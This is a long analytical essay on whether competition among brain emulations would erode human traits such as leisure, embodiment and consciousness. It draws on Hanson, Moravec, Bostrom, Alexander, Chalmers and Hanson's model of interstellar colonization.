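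The published version gives a smaller figure. It accounts for how many windows each call centre had, since workers who can't see the rain should mind it less. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023), sales rose by about 12% for each extra point of happiness, roughly half to two thirds of the earlier estimate. The gain was nearer 20% for complicated calls that involved negotiation, and lower for simple order-taking. Bellet and colleagues attribute most of the gain to workers turning more of their calls into sales.

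Another call-centre study gives some support to Bostrom's gloomy hypothesis. Bellet and colleagues cite a working paper by Coviello and others, which found that American call-centre workers, most of them not in sales, handled calls more slowly when they were in a better mood. The two results are compatible, since a cheerful person may chat for longer and also sell more. Owners might then want negotiators to be cheerful and clerks to be rather flat in mood, and could set each copy's mood to match its job.

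The BT workers were also far from happy. The unhappiest of the five faces was the most common answer, and the average was 2.6. The study is therefore partly about the benefits of being less miserable. It provides no evidence on whether output keeps rising as people become very happy, or on the fear on Bostrom's treadmill.

### Rest, long hours and copies that start again

Happiness made no difference to how long the BT workers spent on breaks, though they had little control over their hours. The best-known evidence on rest comes from the economist John Pencavel, who analysed records of British munitions workers in the First World War, most of them women. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), he found that weekly output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours and more slowly after that. People who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56.

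Hanson's twelve-hour day would come to more than 70 hours a week, even with a day off. If emulations tired as the munitions workers did, an owner would gain almost nothing from the last 14 of those hours and might as well leave them free. But the munitions workers did physical work, and emulations wouldn't have sore backs or a journey home, so they could probably work longer before their output levelled off.

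Free time also doesn't have to include play. The owner wants the worker to recover and would favour whatever restores it fastest, which could be a game or a conversation with friends, but could just as well be sleep. Bostrom's worry is about things people do for their own sake, and the munitions study can only support those that soon raise output enough to make up for the working time lost.

These findings apply most directly to an unaltered copy that lives one continuous life. It has the same brain as the person scanned, so it will probably work harder when cheerful and get less done when exhausted or grieving. An owner who could not edit minds would have good reason to keep such a copy reasonably cheerful and give it time off.

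If the owner resets the copy each day, most of that reason disappears, because the worker has to be rested and cheerful only when the owner saves its state, like Alexander's surgeon who sleeps well once. Suppose an emulation takes a four-week holiday and the owner saves its state on the last morning. A million copies can start from that state, work for one day each and end. They all remember a wonderful holiday and may work better for it, but the population has spent 28 days on leisure and a million days on work. Leisure could therefore be very profitable and still be very rare. If a worker's mother dies, the owner can also avoid the two bad years of grief by going back to a state saved before the worker heard the news.

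The evidence applies even less directly to altered copies. The students added more numbers when they were happy because of the way human brains connect mood to effort, and an owner might change that connection. An owner could also give one saved mind the same calls at every setting of its mood, an experiment that Bellet and colleagues couldn't run. The human studies suggest that a search for the most productive mood should begin around moderately cheerful, at least for sales, but they don't indicate where it would end.

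## Moravec's cyberspace: minds that drop the simulated body

An emulation whose owner has adjusted its mood still sees a room, hears its colleagues and seems to have hands. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected competition to remove this simulated body and its surroundings as well. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), he imagined a distant future in which machines have turned most of the inhabited universe into a computer network. Human minds that have moved into the network live beside programs at least as clever as they are, and everyone works for memory and computing time. Some turn raw matter into more computers, while others sell inventions, broker deals, lend resources or make art. Those who can't earn enough to keep running shrink and disappear, or merge with another venture.

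Moravec thought the humans would do badly because each would need a simulated body, and everything that body dealt with would have to resemble a physical thing. Other programs might appear as animals or demons, files as books or treasure chests, and accounts as coins. Simulating these objects takes computation, and so does running the parts of the human's mind that turn them back into abstract ideas. Moravec compared such a human to someone in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. A chess program avoids both kinds of extra computation because it works directly on a compact description of the position and displays a board only for human players.

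The humans in Moravec's cyberspace couldn't switch their simulated bodies off. Moravec wrote that a person floating in a dark, silent tank begins to hallucinate after twelve hours, though he gave no source. Hanson also expected an upload with no connection to the world to go crazy or attempt suicide. Moravec's humans save money by simplifying their sensory input, but both claims are about minds that receive almost none, so they don't establish how detailed it has to be.

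The emulated minds first replace the simulated body, and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, with simpler programs that have roughly the same effect on their experience. They still perceive places, colours, smells and faces, but the programs supply only the details the minds would notice. They are still at a disadvantage against the AIs, so they are tempted to buy replacements for their innermost mental processes too, bit by bit. Moravec thought the resulting mind might be wonderfully clear, but "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

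Hanson's ems have no smarter rivals, whereas Moravec's humans compete with smarter AIs from the start. This puts more pressure on the humans to change, but it also makes them less likely to get the chance. A human who can't compete with the AIs may run out of money before she can afford her first replacement part. Moravec expected only a few humans to make a living from "human-flavored art".

### What the body and its world would cost

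Moravec estimated that a mind equivalent to a human brain would fit into less than 10¹⁵ bits. He supposed that a simulated body and its surroundings would take a thousand times more storage, for a total of about 10¹⁸ bits per person. If rent were proportional to storage, a mind with a body and surroundings would pay about 1,000 times as much as one without them.

Moravec used these figures to work out how many minds the solar system could hold, not to calculate a rent, and he gave no reason for the factor of a thousand. He also multiplied the full 10¹⁸ bits by a million to get the size of a city, as if each resident needed separate surroundings. If a million residents shared one set of surroundings of 10¹⁸ bits, each one's share would be 10¹² bits, a thousandth of what the brain takes.

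Bostrom, in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He estimated that human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits a second, while the brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and he judged the computation needed to simulate sensory events negligible by comparison. At 10⁸ bits a second, Moravec's allowance of 10¹⁸ bits for one person would take about 317 years to fill, so it could store everything that several people sense in their lifetimes.

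The size of a signal doesn't determine how much computing it takes to produce, though. A weather forecast can be a single number and still require a supercomputer. On Bostrom's lower estimate for the brain, the program that runs the virtual world could use 100 million operations for every bit it sends before the world took as much computing as the mind living in it. That is a large allowance, but a sufficiently detailed world could exceed it.

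Hanson's view of this cost changed over time. In 1994 he expected uploads to withdraw into virtual reality only if it wasn't too expensive. Later, in a mailing-list discussion, he warned that the cost of a vivid, shared, natural-looking world is easy to underestimate. In *The Age of Em*, he wrote that a world an em couldn't tell from a physical one, even on careful examination, might cost many times as much as running the em's brain. But he thought surroundings of video-game quality, which need far less computing, would do for most work and leisure, since people are comfortable and fairly productive with them. Hanson (2023), in *What if Cheap Emulations?*, still expected ems to have beautiful bodies and to live mainly in virtual reality.

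Recent hardware estimates support the lower figure. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the hardware for one human emulation at 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip), costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. If the virtual world needed ten more chips, it would add 0.025% to 0.1% to that cost.

How fast bodiless minds would take over depends on which estimate of the savings is right. Suppose again that a variant starts as one emulation in a million, and that each lineage spends everything it saves on copies. If dropping the body makes a mind a thousand times cheaper, the bodiless variant reaches half the population in two rounds of copying. If it saves only 0.1%, the variant needs about 13,800 rounds, or 265 years of weekly copying. Hanson expects the whole em era to last a year or two. At that lower estimate, keeping the body would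 also be more profitable if it raised a worker's output by more than 0.1%, which seems likely for a mind that grew up with one.

### The parts of the brain that serve the body

Moravec's argument is stronger for the parts of the mind that interpret the senses. In a talk two years later, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) observed that our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He guessed that the programs of his day, which could prove theorems and play chess, had solved about a millionth of the problem of imitating a mind. If so, much of an emulation's hardware would support sensory and motor skills that a contract lawyer hardly needs.

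If 30% of the hardware serves the senses and movement, and a replacement program could do the same job on a tenth of that, the edited lawyer would cost 27% less to run. Her copies would then go from one in a million to half the population in about 44 rounds, less than a year of weekly copying. The 30% is only an illustration, but any sizeable saving of this kind would matter far more than the cost of the virtual office.

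Hanson accepts a modest version of this idea. *The Age of Em* suggests that a virtual world could send lines and areas straight to the neurons that normally extract them from an image, instead of sending every point of light to an emulated eye. On the book's site, Hanson adds that ems may enlarge or shrink particular brain regions. Going further would require knowing where seeing stops and thinking begins. A lawyer who pictures a car crash while reading a witness statement may use the same neurons she uses to look at a car.

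Such a replacement would also be hard to judge. Eon Systems' virtual fly, for example, walked well with ready-made controllers in place of a nerve cord. If an owner replaced part of an emulated lawyer's brain, her contracts might look fine even though she had lost something less visible.

### Whether anyone could edit a copied brain

Hanson forecasts that ems would remain recognisably human because he expects people to be able to copy brains while they still understand them poorly, and so to make only "a limited set of tweaks". He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that copying a brain would be like running an old program on a new computer through an emulator.

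The owner of a program run this way can still make some changes to it. People who play old video games on emulators can find the number that records a player's lives by watching which values change when the player dies, and then set it to 99, but they can't redesign the game by this method. Hanson's tweaks are changes of this kind, and the dispute is over how much they could achieve and how long it would take to get beyond them.

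Hanson argued the point with Rafal Smigrodzki on the Extropians' mailing list in June 2016. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asked readers to imagine receiving dozens of tangled, decades-old financial programs as machine code, without the source code. Extracting a clean, general financial system from them would be very hard, and he thought extracting a generic mind from human brains would be hard for the same reason.

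Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and that whole sciences describe them. He said they organise themselves from a few principles, which take up far less space than the resulting memories. He argued that someone who knew the principles could build a generic mind, keep a person's most important memories and attitudes, and discard the rest. As evidence of modularity, he cited brain-machine interfaces, which bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and move a limb with a few hundred electrodes and some software.

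Hanson answered that one example doesn't show that brains are more modular than ordinary software, and that nobody knows whether the principles would work without masses of other detail. He added that programmers have only limited success when they try to clean up ageing software. This is a fair reply to Smigrodzki's confidence, but ignorance of the brain's structure doesn't support Hanson's forecast either. Some parts of the brain may be tangled and others easy to separate, and the parts that handle input and output are the most likely to be separable.

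The physicist Richard Jones criticized Hanson from the other direction, objecting that evolution had no reason to give the brain a clean layer that someone could copy while ignoring the molecules underneath. Hanson replies in *Age of Em Criticism* that brain scientists do find familiar design principles in brains. He therefore needs brains to be orderly enough to copy but too tangled to redesign. Both can be true if the cells are orderly and the way they work together is tangled, but this leaves a narrow range of cases in which his argument holds.

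In the 1994 essay, Moravec also argues that evolution mostly left old brain systems alone and wrapped new ones around them, which suggests that old systems are hard to change safely. But evolution also removes what no longer helps, as when cave fish lost their eyes, and Moravec expects minds to cut their senses first.

### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander thinks small edits would be enough to make ems inhuman. In his review of *The Age of Em*, he borrows the philosopher Nick Land's idea of an "Ascended Economy", which no longer serves anyone. His example is a company that makes car batteries. Robots replace its workers, algorithms replace its inventor and chief executive, and banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders. The batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other such companies. Each change makes the company more profitable, but the enormous economy that results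 is, he writes, "utterly pointless". Alexander regards Hanson's ems as an early stage of this process, since they have already lost their bodies and the ordinary way of having children.

Alexander then describes how owners could remove more human traits. A psychiatric drug acts on the whole body, but a simulated one could act on a single region of the brain, and owners could test it on expendable copies, as Shulman's groups would. Alexander expected owners to give workers a permanent dose of something like Adderall, a stimulant that improves concentration, to keep their minds from drifting. He was more worried about the brain's reward centres, because an employer who could switch a worker's pleasure on and off would have more control than any slave owner has had.

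Hanson replied that Alexander underestimated what human habits do. He argued that mental traits exist because they once helped people compete, so a sensible owner would repair and repurpose them before discarding them. Breaks, for instance, raise output whether or not the worker is well motivated, so a stimulant may not replace them. But Hanson limited the claim to "the early em era".

A reader commenting on the reply explained why owners would keep looking for more efficient ems. If researchers produced an em that did the same work on 10% less processing power, they could license it for 5% of its wages, and every company in the trade would gain by switching. Another reader, commenting on the later post, traced the disagreement to an assumption, writing that Alexander's fear makes most sense if intelligence is one simple algorithm and human quirks are waste that evolution failed to remove.

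Progress in AI gives this assumption some support. Language models now do long software tasks without bodies, sleep or friends, which is evidence that this kind of work doesn't require human quirks. It is much weaker evidence that those quirks could be removed from a brain that developed with them.

### Early edits and later ones

Hanson is probably right that nobody could redesign a copied mind in the short run. That period may be shorter than he supposes, though, because researchers would first have learned something from emulating parts of brains. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations must come before whole ones.

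Small edits require less understanding of the mind. Doctors already change mood, attention and sexual desire with drugs whose effects they only partly understand, and Alexander says he could suppress a patient's sex drive today with enough Paxil, an antidepressant. So the changes that need the least understanding affect some of the traits that Hanson expects ems to keep. His best defence is that many of these traits are useful, but this has to be true of each trait separately. The defence is more convincing for mind-wandering in a lawyer than in a clerk who checks invoices.

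Limited understanding would protect ems less over a longer period, because owners could search by trial and error. If they had 1,000 possible edits and tested every pair for ten years of the worker's experience, in case some combination slowly drove people mad, they would need to test 499,500 pairs for a total of about 5 million years. At a thousand times human speed, each test would take less than four days, and half a million copies could run them all at once, in a population of trillions according to Alexander's review. Testing every combination of ten edits would be impossible, so owners would search outwards from the human design in small steps. But each step would start from the last accepted edit, so if every step cut running costs by 1%, a hundred steps would cut them by 63%.

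The tests would measure output, so they would protect only the traits that output depends on. For example, an edit that made a lawyer 1% cheaper but indifferent to music would pass.

In a more hopeful 1994 talk, Moravec imagined people who leave Earth and rebuild themselves repeatedly while keeping a small, rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles. He expected them to "remain humanly decent", because a reputation for cheating would harm beings who live indefinitely and remember billions of others. This assumes that a mind's principles can be separated from the rest of it. Hanson thought a similar idea of Smigrodzki's sounded like wishful thinking. Moravec also expected the constitutions to change occasionally and the more successful ones to become more common, so on his account decency would last only as long as it helped them succeed.

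## Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers": whether consciousness would be lost

Moravec expected that after humans had replaced their minds part by part, somebody would still be there, thinking very clearly. Bostrom was less sure. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", the first scenario of his 2004 paper, emulated minds keep buying services that they used to perform for themselves. The economy grows richer and more complex, but it may no longer contain anything conscious.

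### Selling off the parts of a mind

The scenario begins much as Hanson's does, with a few people who upload and make many copies. Neuroscience and AI then advance until engineers can isolate one mental function, such as arithmetic or language, and connect it to functions taken from other uploaded minds. Bostrom calls these parts modules. They may need training before they can work together, and a module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and earn more. Connecting 20 modules directly to one another would take 190 adaptors, one for each pair, while a shared standard would reduce that to 20. Bostrom also imagines several standards coexisting, with some modules specialising in translating between them.

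An emulation might then wonder why it should know arithmetic when it can rent time from "Arithmetic-Modules Inc." to do its accounts. It could reason the same way about language, and eventually about its personal life, which a certified "executive-module" could manage after scanning its goals. The emulation would then contribute little except those goals. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom's later book adds that outsourcing would make minds less distinct from one another, as one would expect if they all rented the same language skills.

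Some emulations would prefer to do their own thinking. Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow vegetables or knit cardigans, and expects more efficient rivals to outcompete them. Clothing factories don't threaten people who knit today, because knitters earn their living in other ways. An emulation on a subsistence wage has no spare income to support a less efficient way of working. If outsourcing got 5% more work out of the same hardware, and outsourcers spent the gain on copies, they would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 283 rounds of copying, or less than five and a half years if they copied weekly.

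Bostrom calls the possible result an uninhabited society. He points out that we value companies and states only for what they do for people, and that a surgeon who removes a damaged piece of brain to help the rest harms nobody. In his view, most of us would care about a strange new kind of mind only if it could have experiences. He does not object to machines replacing biological people, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. But he thinks it would be a catastrophe if the machines that replaced us felt nothing.

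In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a more gradual change. Pleasure and pain might disappear because a complex artificial agent may work better with an explicit numerical ranking of outcomes (a utility function) than with rewards. More radically, the workers might not be conscious at all. Even if emulations came first, competition could produce machines that were "progressively less neuromorphic" (less and less like brains). Engineers might build them from scratch, or owners might enhance emulations so often that little of the human design was left. Bostrom calls this society a "Disneyland with no children". A reader of the blog Slate Star Codex, which quotes the passage, noted that nobody there would want entertainment, so there would be no films and all the work would go into survival and copying.

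For this to happen, five things would have to be true:

- Emulations are conscious to begin with.
- Engineers can separate a mind's functions and run them apart.
- Functions bought from specialists do more work for the money than a whole mind does.
- Conscious experience does no work that an unconscious system couldn't do at least as cheaply.
- A society built from unconscious parts is not conscious as a whole.

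Hanson and his critics have disagreed about whether engineers could separate a copied brain into parts. Even if they could, emulations would still need a reason to buy the parts separately.

### When a whole mind would cost less than its parts

Bostrom allows that the best unit might be about the size of a human mind. A maths module might work well only with a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive module. He sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, and refers readers to economic research on the size of firms, starting with Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937).

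Coase asked why firms exist if markets work well, since a carmaker could, in principle, buy every part and every hour of labour on the open market. He answered that markets are costly to use, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these negotiations with one employment contract, then tells people what to do. But managers make more mistakes as a firm grows, so it expands until organising one more transaction inside the firm costs as much as making it outside.

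By the same reasoning, an emulation would keep a function whenever the cost of coordinating with an outside module exceeded the gain from specialising. If the emulation can do a task itself for *a*, a module charges *b*, and handing over the task and checking the answer costs *k*, outsourcing pays when

*k* < *a* − *b*

Suppose an emulated lawyer's hardware costs $1 an hour, and a module charges one cent for a task that would take her six minutes. Doing the task herself costs ten cents, so outsourcing saves money if the handover takes her less than 5.4 minutes. She can hand over a column of figures in seconds. But explaining the background a module needs to judge whether a client is bluffing might take her an hour, so she would work that out herself.

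Human minds are hard to divide partly because information moves much faster within a brain than between people. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a brain, while speech carries only a few dozen bits a second. This makes it much easier to pass a half-formed thought around one head than to explain it to a colleague. Bostrom replies that technology could remove this difference. Parts of different emulated brains could exchange signals as quickly as parts of one brain do, and engineers could build structures that neurons can't form. Keeping a mind undivided may be best only under the limits of human biology.

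Copying would also make badly matched modules less of an obstacle. Suppose a lawyer and a language module need 1,000 hours of joint training, after which the module saves her three minutes in every hour. A single lawyer would have to work 20,000 hours to make up the training time. If a million copies start from the trained state, each one's share of the training is 3.6 seconds. So the close fit between modules, which Bostrom suggests might keep human-sized minds together, could discourage owners from changing suppliers but wouldn't stop them from replacing the original parts.

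Coase's theory also concerns where a firm's boundary lies, and a firm can change a great deal inside that boundary. For example, it can keep its accounts department but replace the accountants with software. High coordination costs could therefore keep mental functions bundled in units the size of a human mind, even if nothing inside those units resembled a human mind. On the other hand, breaking up a mind might leave conscious pieces, because Bostrom's first modules come from uploaded people, and a large enough piece of a person might still have experiences.

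### Whether selection would keep consciousness

If consciousness has no effect on behaviour, selection can't favour it directly, and it will survive only as long as the kind of processing that produces it. If it does something useful, selection will keep it until something else can do the same job with fewer resources. Conscious animals evolved, which suggests that consciousness was useful, or at least came with something that was.

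A reader of Slate Star Codex made this point with the digger wasp *Sphex*, a standard example of rigid, mechanical behaviour. The reader asked why natural selection produced primates when it could have made ever more elaborate wasps. The explanation may be luck, or it may be that emotions, and perhaps consciousness, gave animals a net advantage by helping them form alliances and change them as conditions changed. Bostrom could answer that evolution had only neurons to work with, so an engineer might find better solutions.

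Other readers suggested particular uses for consciousness. A mind that is aware of its own thinking might notice when somebody is trying to take it over. It could also correct misleading perceptions, as when a colourful object looks grey in dim light, and use itself as a rough model of other minds. One reader objected that people know much less about their own reasoning than they think. A competitor also doesn't gain by explaining all its reasoning to others, since that would reveal the considerations that count against it.

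All these uses are forms of self-monitoring, and ordinary software already does some of this. An antivirus program checks whether anyone has tampered with its files, and a camera adjusts its colours for poor light, yet hardly anyone thinks either has experiences. So even if competitive minds must monitor themselves, it doesn't follow that they must be conscious. To show that they must be, we would need a theory that links experience to a particular function.

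Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, is one such theory. It holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. On this view, an outsourced mind might stay conscious if its modules needed a channel that all of them could read. But broadcasting to every module adds to the work of coordinating them. If the modules could manage with short private messages, like firms that exchange invoices, owners would have a reason to drop the shared channel.

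AI systems now do a good deal of skilled work, but this doesn't settle whether such work requires conscious experience, because people dispute whether the systems have any. If they have none, a lot of well-paid work doesn't require it.

Bostrom also considers whether conscious minds might persist because consciousness, like play, is a reliable sign of other valuable qualities. He doubts it for the reasons he gives about play. Also, customers see only behaviour, so an unconscious system that behaved in the right way would pass. Some customers might pay extra for a companion who really felt something, but nobody has a test that would identify one.

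Even if consciousness added to running costs and brought no benefit, it might last for some time. If dropping it cut those costs by only 1%, unconscious variants would need more than two decades of weekly copying to take over, far longer than Hanson expects the em era to last. No one knows how much consciousness adds to running costs, if anything. When the host of *Superintelligence 18* asked how anyone could find out whether consciousness would survive in such a future, one participant answered that it would take a great deal of neuroscience. We don't understand the physical basis of experience well enough to predict which systems very different from us would have it.

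### Alexander's new children

Scott Alexander suggested that consciousness might return after competition had removed it. In *Growing Children for Bostrom's Disneyland*, a 2014 post on Slate Star Codex, he agreed that competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other would strip away love, art and hobbies. He thought Bostrom went one step further by including consciousness among the losses. Alexander offered "a very faint glimmer of hope", but warned that the second half of the post was closer to science fiction than to argument.

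He imagines an economy of tiny agents that compete over intervals that may be shorter than a millionth of a second. Each can calculate which action pays best, and any agent that does something else dies out. Their behaviour would be as predictable as chemistry. If someone brought a one-metre ball of this economy to Earth in an unbreakable container, scientists might not realise it contained agents. They would study it as a strange region of space with its own physical laws.

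Life evolved in our world under fixed physical laws. Alexander's other example is Conway's Game of Life, a program in which the cells of a grid switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. Its rules are simple, but some patterns can copy themselves. He suggests that patterns of economic activity, which already include business cycles, might do the same. They could then evolve, eventually into intelligent creatures who study the economy as we study matter. No agent would have to give up any profit, because the patterns would consist of everyone's most profitable behaviour. Alexander adds that the new creatures might build a ruthless economy of their own and lose everything again.

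A reader objected that copying requires very specific conditions, and that an economy intelligent agents have designed to be stable may be the least likely place to have them. Someone, apparently Alexander, replied that stock-trading programs already set off feedback loops that occasionally shut down a market. This is weak support, because evolution needs patterns that copy themselves with variations, and a feedback loop only makes one thing grow.

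Another reader asked why competition would eliminate intelligence among small agents but not among large patterns made of them. The reply, again apparently from Alexander, was that the small agents would be intelligent in a limited way but not conscious. That doesn't explain why consciousness would be any less of a handicap for the patterns. Consciousness might last while the patterns evolved slowly and couldn't redesign themselves, but Bostrom's argument would apply once they could.

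A simpler possibility is that the economy as a whole would be conscious. Alexander thinks it might be more like an organism than any of its members are, as an ant colony is compared with an ant. Bostrom relies on the usual assumption that companies and states have no experience beyond that of the people in them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel challenges this assumption in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. He argues that a country takes in information, responds to threats and represents itself in complicated ways, so materialists who would accept that a very strange alien was conscious have trouble explaining why a country isn't. If he is right, a network of modules would be a better candidate than a country, since the modules would exchange far more information. But the network might be a single mind in place of trillions, and there is no particular reason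 to think it would enjoy its existence.

Hanson replied in 2016 to a milder version of the worry. He quotes Alexander, who wonders what it would even mean for heavily altered ems to be conscious, since "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". Hanson took him to be denying consciousness and moral value to anyone absorbed in work, and answered that many of the people we most admire are workaholics. He is right that people absorbed in work can still be conscious. A surgeon performing a difficult operation may think of nothing else and still be vividly aware. But his reply applies to workers whose brains are mostly intact. Hanson also doubted that "thoughtless workers" would be the most productive in the early em era, but Bostrom's outsourcers might think extremely well without experiencing any of it.

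### What gradual replacement can show

Bostrom's scenario involves a loss only if emulations are conscious before anyone takes them apart. The best-known argument that they would be comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains. They might replace the brain bit by bit, or scan it, load the result into a computer and then enhance it.

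Chalmers's argument concerns gradual replacement. If surgeons replaced one of your neurons with a chip that responded to every signal exactly as the neuron did, and then replaced the rest one by one until your whole brain was silicon, you would behave as you always have. If the final version of you had no experiences, they must have either stopped suddenly or faded. A sudden stop seems unlikely, because a single neuron would have made all the difference. If they faded, then at some point your experience of red would be washed out, yet you would sincerely insist that it was as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that it wouldn't fade. He takes this as a reason to think that a digital copy would be conscious too. Prinz (2013) summarises the argument and presents the patient's denial that anything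 has changed as one of its main supports.

The patient's denial is poor evidence, though, because the chips reproduce every signal the neurons would have sent, including those that move the mouth. The patient would say the same thing whether or not the experience had faded. The argument therefore depends on how implausible one finds it that anyone could be so mistaken about their own experience.

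The argument also requires each new part to affect its neighbours exactly as the old part did. A module from Arithmetic-Modules Inc. fails this requirement because it would return the correct total but skip the carrying of digits, the moment of doubt and the second look at the third column, all of which used to affect the rest of the mind. So the argument supports the claim that a faithful emulation would be conscious, but it doesn't establish that a mind that has bought a dozen such modules would be. Chalmers himself treats enhancement as a step after copying.

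This doesn't show that outsourcing would end consciousness. People who use calculators are as conscious as anyone else, and the few people born without a cerebellum, which normally contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, are conscious too. A mind might therefore lose a great deal before its experience was affected, depending on which functions it gave up. But gradual fading is more realistic with bought modules than with Chalmers's chips. The emulation's behaviour would be changing anyway, so a change in what it said about its experience might attract little attention.

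### If no digital emulation is conscious

Some scientists reject the assumption that emulated minds would be conscious in the first place. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts, acting together, shape its own past and future states more than they would separately. This quantity, called Φ (phi), depends on the system's physical causes and effects, whatever program it is running. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), Tononi and Christof Koch argued that an ordinary digital computer would experience next to nothing even while it simulated a human brain perfectly, because its transistors influence each other very differently from the way neurons do. Under the theory, a machine with physical connections like those in a brain could be conscious.

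The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a different reason for doubt. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he questions whether consciousness is a form of computation. Brains keep bodies alive, and Seth suspects that experience depends on this, perhaps even on the way cells constantly rebuild themselves. If so, a simulated brain may not feel anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Seth doesn't claim to have proved this, and he thinks consciousness in machines becomes more plausible as they become more like brains or living things.

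If either view is right, consciousness would be lost when emulations on ordinary computers replaced biological people, much earlier than in Bostrom's scenario, and later outsourcing would make no difference. Hanson's economy and Shulman's superorganisms would also lack consciousness. The loss would be very hard to notice, because a faithful emulation of someone who believes she is conscious would say that she was.

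Caplan accused Hanson of building *The Age of Em* on an extreme version of the claim that ems are as human as we are, while seeming to avoid the philosophy of mind. Hanson treated this as a complaint about language and emphasis. That answer is fair for his predictions about wages, since an unconscious worker competes for jobs just as well as a conscious one. But his more favourable judgement of the em world depends on consciousness, because he counts how many creatures find their lives worth living.

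If integrated information theory is right, the choice of hardware would also matter morally. Emulations might be conscious on chips wired like brains but not on ordinary ones, and owners who cared only about cost would buy whichever chips were cheaper to run.

Neither view is secure. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that integrated information theory assigns such high Φ to some very simple grids of logic gates that they would be more conscious than people. Tononi accepted the implication, but many critics treat it as a reason to reject the theory. A large experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 tested the theory's predictions against those of global workspace theory, and the results challenged both.

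On Seth's view, experience should fade or stop as chips replace living neurons, so he has to explain what is wrong with Chalmers's argument. He answers that the replacement may be impossible, because neurons do far more than pass on signals, and an object that did everything a neuron does might have to be another living neuron. That would undermine the thought experiment but wouldn't stop anyone from building emulations for work. A lender needs a copy that drafts contracts as well as the original lawyer did, and a program could do that while leaving out whatever in her cells made her conscious.

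## Hanson's race for space: what it costs to keep human values

In most of the scenarios so far, a lender, an employer or a government could decide to keep a mind that doesn't earn enough to support itself. Between the stars, where a message takes years to arrive, this protection would be much harder to provide. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who spread through unclaimed territory and keep whatever they reach first. He concluded that selection would eventually produce a frontier of colonists who put nearly everything they have into moving faster. A society that spent part of its wealth on art, play or a large and happy population would arrive late. How much it would lose depends a good deal on when it does the spending.

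### Seeds and oases

Hanson models space as empty except for "oases" such as stars. A colony grows at an oasis for a while, then launches "seeds", each of which tries to found a new colony at another oasis. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy some seeds on the way. The colonists choose how long to stay, how far and how fast to send their seeds, and how tough to make them. The model is the same whether the colonists are biological or emulated.

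The result needs several assumptions. Colonies differ in what they want, and each is free to act on it. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first owns the oasis. Hanson thinks enforcement would be especially hard when seeds travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Technology has stopped improving, and colonies spend nothing on defending their oases. Finally, the expansion has gone on long enough for selection at the frontier to be complete.

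The number of seeds that a colony delivers safely to the next place is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the wealth the colony has built up by the time it launches, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. At the very front, Hanson shows, selection drives *G* down to 1. If frontier colonies could each found two new ones, some of them could launch a little earlier, found only one, and pull ahead of the rest. The stable frontier therefore moves at the highest speed at which a line of colonies can just replace itself.

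Suppose a colony's wealth doubles every year, and one seed costs as much as the colony started with. Seeds fly ten light years at half the speed of light, and one in a thousand survives. The colony needs about ten years to afford a thousand seeds, and the flight takes 20, so the front advances ten light years every 30 years. A colony that waits an eleventh year can launch 2,000 seeds and found two colonies instead of one, but each hop then takes 31 years. After about 900 years, a line of colonies that always waits the extra year has made 29 hops and its rivals have made 30, so the rivals reached the oases it is now reaching almost 30 years earlier.

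Frontier colonists would also put far more resources into better seeds. If the danger per light year is constant, a seed that is twice as tough needs only the square root of the number of launches. For example, if one plain seed in a trillion would survive, one in a million would survive if the seeds were twice as tough, so a colony would accept putting up to a million times as many resources into each one.

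Hanson compares colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The colonists want resources that support fast growth, and large projects such as collecting most of a star's light may take too long to be worth starting. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry after the front instead of building anything lasting. The hurry eases a little with distance, as each generation that drops back stays longer at its oases and cares less about its position.

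The resources that the first wave of colonists leaves behind might matter a great deal to anyone with human values. Hanson mentions that a slower wave with different goals could follow and use what the first ignored. If both waves set out from the same place and the later one travelled at 79% of the speed, it would reach about half the volume the first wave did, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. At 90% of the speed, it would reach 73%. So a society that prefers slow projects might still inherit a large territory, as long as the first wave had finished with it. Hanson did not analyse such waves in detail, and named this as perhaps the most serious omission in the paper.

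Hanson wrote the paper mainly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Some had expected selection to favour gentler civilisations. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only those that gave up material growth would survive the limits of their home systems, and that they would then fill the galaxy. But a civilisation that survives a crisis at home by giving up growth will still reach other stars later than one that survives it another way.

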